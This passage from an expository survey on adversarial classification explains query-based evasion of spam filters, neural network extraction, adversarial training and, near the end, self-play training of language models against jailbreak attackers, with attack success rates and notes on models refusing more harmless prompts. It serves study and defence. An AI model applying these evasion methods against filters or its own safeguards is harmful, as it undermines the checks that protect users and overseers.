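The rest is easy because the lowest-cost evasion changes only one feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. If two features have weights of 3 and 4 and cost 1 and 2 per unit, lowering the score by 5 costs about 1.67 with the first feature and 2.5 with the second. Any mix of the two costs something in between. Brückner and Scheffer's attacker instead spreads its changes over all the features, because its cost is a squared distance. Changing only one feature is also less realistic for text, since the message would have to repeat one innocent word as often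 as necessary.

### Features that are present or absent

The halving trick fails when a word can only be present or absent. An attacker may not even be able to tell whether a word matters. A word matters if there are two messages that differ only in that word and get different labels. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

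Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. For example, a filter might give three words scores of 4, 6 and 9 and a fourth word a score of 0.5. If it blocks messages that score above 10, the fourth word matters, because a message with the first two words scores exactly 10 and gets through, but adding the fourth gets it blocked. If the threshold is 11, the fourth word never matters, because no combination of 4, 6 and 9 adds up to 11. Even an attacker who knew every word's score would have to solve a subset-sum problem to find out whether the fourth word matters.

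Fortunately for the attacker, it doesn't need the answer. Lowd and Meek give a method that finds an evasion at no more than twice the minimal cost, provided that every change costs the same. The attacker starts with the accepted message and lists the ways in which it differs from the ideal spam message. It then keeps trying two kinds of simplification:

- undo one of the changes
- replace two of the changes with a single new one

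The algorithm keeps a simplification if the message still gets through, and stops when no further simplification works. Each simplification it keeps removes one change, and each round tests at most about n³ combinations, so the number of queries is polynomial.

For example, suppose the ideal spam message scores 10 points above the threshold. Adding "seminar" or "syllabus" would lower the score by 5 each, "invoice", "memo" or "deadline" by 4 each, and "lunch" by 1. The attacker doesn't know these numbers. It starts with a delivered message that contains the last four words, which lower the score by 13. It can drop "lunch", which leaves a reduction of 12. Dropping another word would leave only 8, and replacing two of the remaining words with "seminar" would leave only 9. The attacker therefore stops with three added words, 1.5 times the minimum, since "seminar" and "syllabus" together would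 have been enough.

To see why the attacker makes at most twice the minimum number of changes, let g be the required reduction in score and m the smallest number of changes that achieves it. At least one of those m changes must lower the score by g/m or more. Now suppose the attacker has stopped with more than 2m changes. Undoing any one of them must leave a total reduction of less than g. The remaining changes number at least 2m, so they can form m pairs, and some pair must lower the score by less than g/m. Replacing that pair with the single stronger change would still have achieved the required reduction, so the attacker should not have stopped. The full proof also deals with changes that appear in both the attacker's set and the smallest set.

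### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy (logistic regression) model. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate, and used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The simulated spammer didn't know the full list of features. It worked with 23,000 words from an English dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. The adversarial cost was 1 for each word added or disguised.

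The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. In the table, the cost ratio is the cost of the attacker's disguise divided by the minimal cost.

| Word list and filter | Median words changed | Median cost ratio | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
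| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half the runs came within 17% of the minimal cost, and the worst were 50% above it, as in the three-word example. Using the shorter lists took roughly a tenth of the queries, but against naive Bayes it also required about ten more words per message. Naive Bayes was harder to evade because it had fewer large weights, so the spammer had to combine many weak words.

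These figures exclude the runs that could not start, which were 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. In those runs, the attacker found no pair of messages that differed in one feature and got different labels, because it could change only the body of the message and other features determined the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer would succeed by changing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

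The experiment made the attacker's task harder by using strict filters. They blocked 10% of legitimate mail, although Lowd and Meek think inconsistent labelling inflated that figure. A filter that users would tolerate has to be more lenient, so spam would need less disguise to get past it.

### Evasion without reverse engineering

The method for continuous features recovers the classifier's weights, but *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can evade a classifier without doing so. The paper studies classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the accepted ones form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

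If the blocked set is convex and the cost adds up the changes to each feature, the attacker can use a simple search. All inputs within a given budget form a diamond around the ideal input, with 2D corners for D features. Each corner uses the whole budget on one feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, convexity implies that it blocks the whole diamond, so the minimal cost must be higher than the budget. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an evasion whose cost equals the budget. Either result narrows the range in which the minimal cost can lie.

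With 1,000 features, each step takes at most 2,000 queries. If the attacker initially knows the minimal cost only to within a factor of 1,024, seven steps narrow that to within 10%, using at most 14,000 queries in total. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a near-minimal cost for this whole family with fewer than D queries.

Learning the boundary of an arbitrary convex set can take exponentially many queries, so an attacker may be able to evade a classifier easily even when copying it is practically impossible.

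The result is sensitive to the attacker's costs. If cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal input, the inputs within a budget form a round ball, which has no corners to test. Nelson and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an attacker then needs at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries to get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimal cost. Getting within a factor of two takes at least 1.3 million queries with 100 features and more than 10⁶² with 1,000. But this is a bound for the hardest convex classifier, and linear ones are much easier.

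A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. When the accepted set is the convex one, the method of Nelson and colleagues samples it at random and needs a number of queries that grows roughly as D⁵. With 100 features, that is about ten billion queries, even without the constant and logarithmic factors.

### Combined filters

When features are either present or absent, a classifier that isn't a single linear filter can be much harder to evade. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier that accepts only two inputs, one of which suits the attacker better. The attacker starts with the other one, and every new query returns "blocked" until the attacker happens to try the better input. If there are 40 possible changes, and reaching the better input takes exactly 20 of them, the attacker has about 138 billion combinations to try.

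Two linear filters are enough to build this classifier. A linear filter can single out one exact message by counting how many features match it and accepting only a perfect match. A provider that delivers whatever either of two such filters accepts will deliver exactly two messages. Stevens and Lowd (2013) examine this kind of combination in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*. If the features were continuous, the blocked set would be convex, and the diamond search would handle it easily. The difficulty arises because the features are discrete, so the attacker can only include a word or leave it out.

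Combining filters does not necessarily make them safe. A usable filter has to accept a huge variety of mail, which gives the attacker many more targets than a filter that delivers only two messages.

### Extracting neural networks

Cryptographers study the harder problem of recovering an entire neural network from its outputs. They mostly work on ReLU networks, whose units pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), the best earlier attack needed polynomially many queries but exponential computing time. The paper presents an attack that is polynomial in both and demonstrates it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

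Attacks of this type needed the network's raw numerical output. A spammer sees only whether a message arrives. Cryptographers call this the hard-label setting. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that in theory recovers an equivalent ReLU network from labels alone. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) then claimed an attack that runs in polynomial time.

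*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this. The attack relies on observing each unit switch between on and off, but some units are almost always on. Even one such unit can stop the attack, and observing it switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes recovering these units from their effects on later layers, which reduces the number of queries.

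Research on this question continued in 2026. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments on LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove the assumption that the attacker knows the network's layout, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) aims for a complete attack from labels alone.

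This research has limited implications for evasion. An attacker with a perfect copy would be fully informed and could plan its evasions without sending another query. But the difficulty of extracting deep networks doesn't protect them from evasion, for the same reason that convex classifiers can be hard to copy but easy to evade. The theory also assumes that the network's inputs can be arbitrary real numbers, which suits images better than email.

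### Limiting queries and changing the filter

Nelson and colleagues list several practical obstacles for the attacker. The attacker may see the classifier's answers only partly or with errors, may not know all the features, and must query with real objects, such as emails, rather than arbitrary lists of numbers. A provider can add to these obstacles by limiting queries.

If a provider allowed 100 test messages per account per day, a single account would need about 90 days to send the 9,000 queries required by the least query-intensive attack in the table. A spammer with 90 accounts could finish in a day, and Lowd and Meek suggest sending queries in parallel. They also say that they designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to minimise queries, and that domain knowledge could cut the number significantly.

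A query limit helps even if the attacker can partly get around it. In the Boolean method, the attacker always has a message that gets through, and each further query only offers a chance of finding one that needs fewer changes. If the provider cuts the search short, the attacker is left with a more heavily altered message. In game-theoretic terms, the limit raises the manipulation cost, and a provider could model it that way. It won't stop an attacker who would still profit from the more heavily altered message.

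A provider could also try to detect the queries. The searches above test many variants of one message, and Nelson and colleagues concede that an attacker who starts from their ideal message makes their intentions easier to infer. They ignore this to analyse the strongest possible attack. A cautious attacker could hide the tests among unrelated messages, but this would take more queries. Neither Nelson and colleagues nor Lowd and Meek measure how well a provider could spot the pattern.

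The theory is weakest for filters that change, as real ones often do, and both papers leave this case open. A binary search relies on earlier answers staying true, so if the filter changes partway through, the attacker may rule out the region it should be searching. But a filter retrained on mostly the same mail will have similar weights, so a message that evaded the old filter will probably evade the new one. Randomising the filter also makes its answers less reliable, but how much this helps the defender seems to depend heavily on the circumstances. An analysis summarised in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) found that the defender's best policy tended to be either to randomise uniformly or not to randomise at all.

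### When secrecy hurts the learner

Keeping the classifier secret means an attacker can only guess at it. However, *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can backfire when the people who adapt are ordinary applicants, as in the earlier lending example.

The bank in that example set its cut-off at 650 to accept everyone with a natural score of at least 600, since applicants would raise their scores by up to 50 points. If the bank keeps the cut-off secret and applicants believe it is 640, those with natural scores from 600 to 639 raise them only to 640, and those from 640 to 649 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The applicants' 10-point error leads the bank to refuse everyone with a natural score from 600 to 649, although it wanted to lend to all of them.

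Overestimating the cut-off does less damage. If applicants believe it is 660, those with natural scores from 600 to 609 think it is out of reach and give up, but everyone with a higher natural score gets a loan.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the increase in the learner's error rate when people respond to their own guess instead of the actual classifier:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

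Here f is the actual classifier and f̂ is the guess. The paper calls the set of people whose results change because of the secrecy the enlargement set. Secrecy can correct errors as well as cause them, but it can't correct more than the classifier would make in the open. The price is therefore at least the share of people in the enlargement set minus twice the open error rate. If secrecy changes the result for 10% of applicants and the open classifier is wrong about 3%, the price is at least 4 percentage points.

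The paper tests this by simulating manipulation of 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Each applicant learned the rule from a sample of other people's results, then altered its own features. Secrecy reduced the learner's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small and by about 4 when each applicant had 4,096 examples. The labels came from Prosper's risk grades rather than from whether people repaid.

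Applicants with few contacts had less to learn from. When samples were small, the secret rule refused about half of the qualified applicants whom an open rule would have approved. In one case drawn from the platform's social network, an applicant would have been approved without changing her features, but she changed them because nearly everyone she was connected to had been refused, and she was then refused too.

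Hiding a classifier can reduce its error, as Ghalme and colleagues found in a simulation where the population was a mixture of two overlapping bell curves. When secrecy hurts, it does so because the learner no longer knows how people will respond. Ghalme and colleagues also show that this problem largely disappears if the learner knows how people form their guesses about the classifier, because it can then choose one that works well against those guesses.

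Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar conclusion for a learner that keeps updating its classifier. In their model, people see only past classifiers, such as last year's university admission cut-offs, and respond to a weighted average of them. The weight on each older classifier shrinks by a factor of γ per round. In the worst case, secrecy can multiply the learner's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

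Their explanation is that people who know the rule and can't satisfy it leave their features alone, so the learner observes the original features. When people are guessing, they may change their features for no benefit, and the learner can't tell what the original input was. Shao and colleagues show that this ambiguity alone can multiply the number of mistakes by the number of different inputs that people can disguise as the same one. These are worst-case results for learners that don't randomise, so typical losses could be much smaller.

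Neither paper gives an email provider much reason to publish its spam filter's weights. In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, the only effect of secrecy on results is that some people who would have been accepted under an open rule are rejected. This hurts a bank because many of these people are creditworthy. If only spammers adapt to a filter, everyone affected is a spammer, and the provider gains from their mistakes.

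### How well informed is the follower?

Lowd and Meek's results partly support the Stackelberg assumption. An attacker that sees only labels can usually evade a linear filter that stays in place long enough, with changes nearly as small as those a fully informed attacker would make. A provider is probably mistaken to rely on the attacker's ignorance to make evasion difficult. The assumption is weaker for filters that change quickly, and for combined filters with yes-or-no features, where the worst cases would take more queries than an attacker could realistically make.

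But two disguises with similar costs can have no words in common. In the example with six words, the querying attacker added "invoice", "memo" and "deadline", while a fully informed one would have added "seminar" and "syllabus". A learner that only needs to predict whether evasion is worthwhile could treat these attackers as nearly the same. The adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues, however, predicts the exact form of each disguised message, so here it would look for the wrong words.

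Sometimes the provider would prefer the attacker to be well informed. In the opening example of a lenient and a strict filter, the strict filter worked because the spammer could see that rewording wasn't worthwhile. A spammer who wrongly believed the filter was lenient would reword anyway, and the provider would lose 11 instead of 6. The provider would then benefit from allowing some queries, since the spammer might learn from a few failed campaigns that the filter is strict.

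## Training against a simulated attacker

A learner that cannot solve a Stackelberg game exactly, for instance because its classifier is a neural network, can simulate the game instead. It trains a classifier, simulates an attack on it, adds the attacked messages to the training data with their true labels, and trains again. This loop works with any learning algorithm because it changes only the training data. Li and Vorobeychik formalized this common practice as an algorithm, RAD, and derived its guarantees.

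### Retraining until nothing new arrives

RAD needs a rule that gives the message an attacker would send in place of each spam message, for any filter. In one version of the model, the attacker looks for the cheapest variant that gets through, and sends the original if every such variant costs too much. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a filter on the original messages and all disguises collected so far.
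2. For each original spam message, compute the attacker's reply to this filter.
3. Add every reply that is not yet in the collection, labelled as spam.
4. Stop if step 3 added nothing, and otherwise return to step 1.

In the two-word example, the first filter is naive Bayes, which delivers only the message with both "agenda" and "minutes". The simulated spammer changes the other three forms into that one, which adds 15,376 copies of it to the training data per million spam messages. The original messages stay in the training data, so a learner that minimizes errors on each form now blocks all four. The spammer then has no disguise that gets through, so the next round adds no messages and the loop stops. The final filter is the worst-case filter, which the learner of Dalvi and colleagues missed because it replaced the original spam with the disguised versions.

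When the loop stops, the training data already contain the attacker's reply to the final filter. This gives the guarantee:

loss on all collected data ≥ final filter's loss after the attack ≥ lowest loss any filter could have after the attack

Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the damage. The bound can be loose, since a spam message with ten disguised versions in the collection counts eleven times, although the attacker will send only one version. The bound also doesn't show how far the final filter is from the best one.

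The guarantee holds only if the loop stops, which it always does eventually if the number of possible messages is finite. In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, the loop stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. The learner must also only add examples, so the guarantee no longer holds if it removes or reweights some to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate mail. Finally, the attacker must have only one best reply, and the rule for the attacker's reply must give exactly that reply.

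Computing the attacker's best evasion exactly is the hardest condition to meet, because the problem is NP-hard in many models. Li and Vorobeychik use a search that changes one randomly chosen feature at a time and restarts from many random points. They can still prove a weaker guarantee if the search sometimes misses the best evasion. With 1,000 spam messages and a 1% chance of a miss on each, the limit on errors rises by about 19, with 95% confidence.

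They also developed a mixed-integer programming method that solves the Stackelberg game for linear filters. It could handle only dozens of features, while RAD handled thousands and performed nearly as well.

### Words the filter does not look at

Retraining can adjust only the weights of features that the filter measures. Designers usually drop less informative features to limit overfitting, but Li and Vorobeychik showed in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) that this can help an attacker.

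Suppose "money" and "cash" are both signs of spam, and a filter's designer keeps only "money" as a feature because "cash" adds little information. The filter is almost as accurate on old mail, but a spammer can easily write "cash" instead. Adding the reworded messages to the training data doesn't help much, because the filter can't distinguish them from other messages without the word "money".

Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 features from a pool of 3,000. They then simulated an attacker with limits on how many queries it could make and how much it could change an email. The classifiers tended to need more features to reach their lowest error under attack than on untampered mail. A classifier likely to face evasion should therefore keep more features than ordinary testing would suggest, even at some risk of overfitting.

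The attack did more damage when the spammer could swap similar words or letters, for example by writing "claerance" for "clearance". Lowd and Meek's cost function adds up the changes to each feature, so such a swap counts as removing one word and adding another. This overstates the spammer's loss, which is almost nothing.

As a simple remedy, Li and Vorobeychik merge all the words that an attacker could exchange into one feature, which records whether any of them appears. They found that this made classifiers considerably harder to evade. However, the designer has to know the possible substitutions in advance, and merging discards some useful evidence, since a deliberate misspelling is probably a better sign of spam than the correctly spelled word.

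### Adversarial training of neural networks

For neural networks, the same loop goes by the name of adversarial training. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace its standard form to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, which sets the problem

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(X + η), Y) ]

Here f_θ is a network with weights θ, X is an image, Y is its true label, and η is the attacker's change to the image. With the usual limit ε on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The attacker faces no penalty for changes within the limit and cannot make larger ones. Its only aim is to raise the learner's loss, so this is a zero-sum game.

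The program takes a small batch of images and changes each one, typically in about ten steps that raise the loss. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, discards those images, and continues with the next batch. Li and Vorobeychik point out that their guarantee doesn't cover methods that alternate attacks with single weight adjustments in this way, especially if altered examples replace the originals. The network may become vulnerable again to an attack it handled earlier.

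### An attacker that maximizes the wrong quantity

Robey and colleagues found a different problem, in the loss function ℓ. Both players ultimately care about whether the network's label is right. The error is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and a tiny change to an image or a weight usually leaves the error the same, so methods that follow a slope cannot use it. Both players therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With logarithms to base 2, cross-entropy is at least 1 whenever the label is wrong, so it is an upper bound on the error.

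An upper bound on the error is much more useful to the learner than to the attacker, because lowering the bound limits the error, while raising it need not increase the error at all.

Suppose an image belongs to one of ten classes and the attacker can make one of two changes. After the first change, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the rest 0.10 each. The predicted label is still right, but the cross-entropy loss is about 3.2 bits. After the second change, the correct class has a probability of 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51. The predicted label is now wrong, but the loss is about 1.03 bits. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy will pick the first change and fail, although the second would have succeeded.

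This breaks the minimax argument. A learner that minimizes the highest cross-entropy may still be unprepared for the attacks that cause the most errors. Anyone who uses the same attack to test the network will also overestimate its robustness.

Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one. In the example, the best margin is −0.01 after the first change and 0.02 after the second, so the attacker picks the second. A positive margin means the predicted label is wrong, so an attacker that finds the largest margin will find a successful attack whenever one exists. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy, so the two players now optimize different functions and the game is no longer zero-sum.

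This is a weaker sense of "non-zero-sum" than in the spam models. The attacker still aims only to cause errors and has no profits or costs of its own. The reformulation is a better way to compute a worst-case defence.

Robey and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized network. The table shows the percentage of images the network labelled correctly. The last two columns use an automated attack that none of the networks trained against. The "best" version of a network is the one that did best on held-out images during training, and the column for unaltered images uses that version.

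| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | Under attack, best version | Under attack, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.7 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Margin, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| Margin, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

With the usual method, the network becomes less robust late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting. The margin method almost removes it. But with ten steps, both methods give the same robustness if the developer keeps the best version of the network. The extra point in the last row may come from the longer attack rather than the margin.

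The margin attack also measures robustness well. On nine published networks, its estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard test suite that takes far more computation. But an existing attack with the same number of steps was slightly stronger on eight of the nine and equal on the other. These results suggest that the flaw in the minimax argument, though real, has little effect on carefully trained and tested networks.

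### Whether the loop settles

A learner that retrains on the latest attacks can stop only when it reaches a classifier that is the best one for the attacks it provokes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists if the permitted weights form a closed, bounded and convex set, the loss is convex in the weights, and the distribution of attacks changes continuously with the weights. Neural networks violate the convex-loss condition. A spammer who only needs to get below a threshold can violate the continuity condition, because a tiny change to the filter may make the spammer switch to a completely different disguise.

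The theorem also does not give a method for finding the resting point, which may be a poor solution. In the earlier example with one data point and a true value of 3, repeated retraining pushed the weight up without limit. If the designer caps the weight at 10, the theorem's conditions hold, and the only resting point is at the cap. Retraining then converges, but the attacker shrinks the feature to about 0.08, so the prediction is about 0.77. A learner that committed to a weight of 2 would have predicted 2, which is much closer to the true value.

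### Language models as players

Language models have a problem similar to that of spam filters. People reword harmful requests to get past a model's safety training, and an overly cautious model refuses harmless requests. Developers commonly collect successful attacks, train the model to resist them, and then collect more. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained an attacking model and a defending model together.

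*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A separate judge model decides whether the rewritten request and the answer are harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains by giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses what the defender gains. Half the starting requests are harmless, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

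Liu and colleagues prove that if this kind of zero-sum game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. They count an answer as safe if its reward is at least zero, and they give a plain refusal a reward of exactly zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium cannot be negative. If any prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the game would not be in equilibrium.

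The result depends on the judge, whose ratings define "safe." Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The game used in training is not quite zero-sum, because the attacker also earns a reward for preserving the intent of the original request.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against zero-sum payoffs. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests and to deflect harmless ones by giving safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. The defender earns rewards for the opposite behaviour. A judge compares two answers at a time, and an attack that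 changes the meaning of the request loses automatically.

They also use separate models for the attacker and the defender, because they expect a model that can write harmful attacks to be unsafe as a defender. Training penalizes each model for moving away from its original behaviour. For the attacker, this penalty resembles a manipulation cost, but it is meant to keep the text readable and the training manageable, not to estimate what a real attacker would lose.

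Paulus and colleagues claim that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium, but they derive this for an idealized defender that can choose its answer to each prompt separately. The best answer to one prompt then doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the defender gains little by anticipating the attacker. In a real network, the same weights produce all the answers, so the attacker's choice of prompts affects what the defender learns. The idealized defender's answer can also depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, while the real defender receives only the rewritten prompt.

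*MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best answer to every possible prompt, even one the attacker would never send. The difference matters when the game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker may then have no reason to send some prompt that would produce an unsafe answer, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't require the defender to respond well to a prompt that is never sent. *MAGIC* concludes that at its equilibrium the defender is safe against every prompt. This is nearly true by definition if every prompt has a safe answer, and the hard part is training a defender that meets the definition.

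### Gains over ordinary safety training

Liu and colleagues compared their method with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks, an approach that resembles ordinary safety training. In both cases, they also trained the defender on ordinary conversations to preserve its general abilities. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on four public test sets.

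| | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained by self-play | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 |

Self-play was clearly better on three of the four. It made the model slightly more cautious. The model answered 96.9% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 98.8% after training on fixed attacks.

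Part of self-play's advantage probably comes from more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the attacker used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, presumably because the defender kept learning to resist whichever one had been working.

Paulus and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The results are also percentages of successful attacks, but a different judge scored the attacks, so the results are not comparable with the figures above.

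| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging over recent versions | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Most of the improvement remained when the attacker didn't learn. Training against a learning attacker roughly halved the number of attacks that still succeeded on WildJailbreak but made little difference on HarmBench. The choice of judge had a larger effect, as did taking the training attacks and answers from a moving average of each model's recent versions. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without this averaging, the models overfit to recent changes. Such overfitting would resemble the cycle in the 2004 spam simulation.

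Their defender also became more cautious. The Qwen version answered 94.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 100%. A version based on Llama 3.1, another open model, answered 69.9%, down from 98.8%. The loss is large for the Llama version, though Paulus and colleagues describe the loss as slight. That version did improve on a second test of the same kind.

### Attacks outside the simulation

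The main limit of all these methods is that the defence is only as good as the simulated attacker. Robey and colleagues include an extreme case, a network trained against a weak, single-step attack. By the end of training, it labelled 94% of images correctly under that attack but only 75% of unaltered images, so it had probably learned to exploit some quirk of the attack. Under a stronger attack with the same limit on pixel changes, it labelled none correctly.

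Paulus and colleagues trained only against readable prompts, and adaptive attacks that used unreadable text succeeded much more often against their defenders.

Li and Vorobeychik are more optimistic, and report that RAD held up well against several kinds of attackers that behaved differently from the simulated one. The direction of the mismatch is likely to matter. Suppose that, in the two-word example, RAD simulates a spammer who values delivery at only 0.5, less than the cost of adding one word. The simulated spammer never disguises anything, so RAD stops immediately with naive Bayes. A real spammer who values delivery at 20 then gets every message through.

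The opposite mistake, overestimating the attacker, does far less harm. If the learner sets the value of delivery at 20 when it is actually 0.5, RAD blocks all four forms and makes only slightly more errors than naive Bayes. The harm is this small only because so few legitimate messages contain both words.

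## Estimating an attacker whose goals are unknown

Spammers keep their finances private, so a real provider could easily misjudge what delivery is worth to them, as the learner did in the last RAD example. Rios Insua and colleagues therefore argue that defenders should not treat the attacker's payoffs and beliefs as known numbers. In their method, adversarial risk analysis, the learner represents its beliefs about the attacker as probability distributions and uses these to work out how likely each attack is.

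The method is for choosing the learner's action only, not for finding an equilibrium. The learner treats the attacker's move as an uncertain event and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

### From beliefs about the attacker to a label

Naveiro and colleagues apply this method to the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues. Their filter works in four steps:

1. It learns from clean mail how common spam is and how likely each message is as spam and as legitimate mail.
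2. When a message x' arrives, it lists every original x that a spammer could have turned into x', including x' itself.
3. For each original, it draws payoffs and beliefs for the spammer at random from the learner's distributions and computes that spammer's best change. It repeats this many times (1,000 in the experiments). The share of draws in which the spammer turns x into x' is the estimate of q(x → x'), the probability of that attack.
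4. It picks the label c with the highest expected utility.

Apart from a constant factor, the expected utility of label c is

U(c, spam) × P(spam) × Σ q(x → x') × P(x | spam) + U(c, legitimate) × P(legitimate) × P(x' | legitimate)

where the sum runs over the originals from step 2. Under common knowledge, every q is either 0 or 1, and the sum is the one that Dalvi and colleagues use. Uncertainty about the spammer turns these weights into fractions.

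In step 3, each simulated spammer chooses the change a that maximizes

P_a × U_A(blocked, a) + (1 − P_a) × U_A(delivered, a)

Here U_A is the spammer's utility, including the cost of the change, and P_a is the probability that the spammer expects the filter to block the altered message.

The learner can often make a reasonable guess about payoffs, but P_a is harder to estimate. What the spammer expects depends on how it thinks the filter works, and the filter's decision depends on what the learner thinks the spammer will do. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress early by centring the distribution for P_a on the learner's own estimate of the probability that the altered message is spam, and adding some spread. In principle the learner could model several more levels of beliefs about beliefs. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the learner has no more information,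 and using a distribution there that favours no particular answer.

### Two possible spammers

Suppose the spam in the two-word example comes from one of two kinds of spammer, both of whom expect to face naive Bayes. The first earns 20 from each delivered message and disguises everything that naive Bayes would block. The second earns only 1.5 per message, so it will add one missing word at a cost of 1, but not the two words that x needs. The learner assigns an 80% probability to facing the first kind. The table gives numbers per million spam and per million legitimate messages, as before.

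| Form of the message | Legitimate | Expected spam | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1,000 | 2,436 | Spam |
| x with "agenda" | 500 | 0 | Legitimate |
| x with "minutes" | 500 | 0 | Legitimate |
| x with both words | 250 | 13,145 | Spam |

This filter blocks 1,250 legitimate messages and stops all spam from both kinds of spammer. A filter built on the assumption that delivery is certainly worth 20 would deliver x, making 250 errors if that assumption were right and 12,432 if it were wrong, or 2,686 on average. The worst-case filter blocks all four forms and makes 2,250 errors.

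The 80% estimate doesn't have to be accurate, because the learner should block x whenever it thinks the chance of facing the second kind of spammer is above about 8%.

A spammer that the learner's simulations don't cover is more dangerous. If delivery is worth only 0.5, the spammer adds no words, and the filter delivers the two forms with one added word. It then misses 3,194 spam messages, or about 20%. Running more simulations wouldn't help, since every simulated spammer comes from the same distributions.

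### The spam experiments

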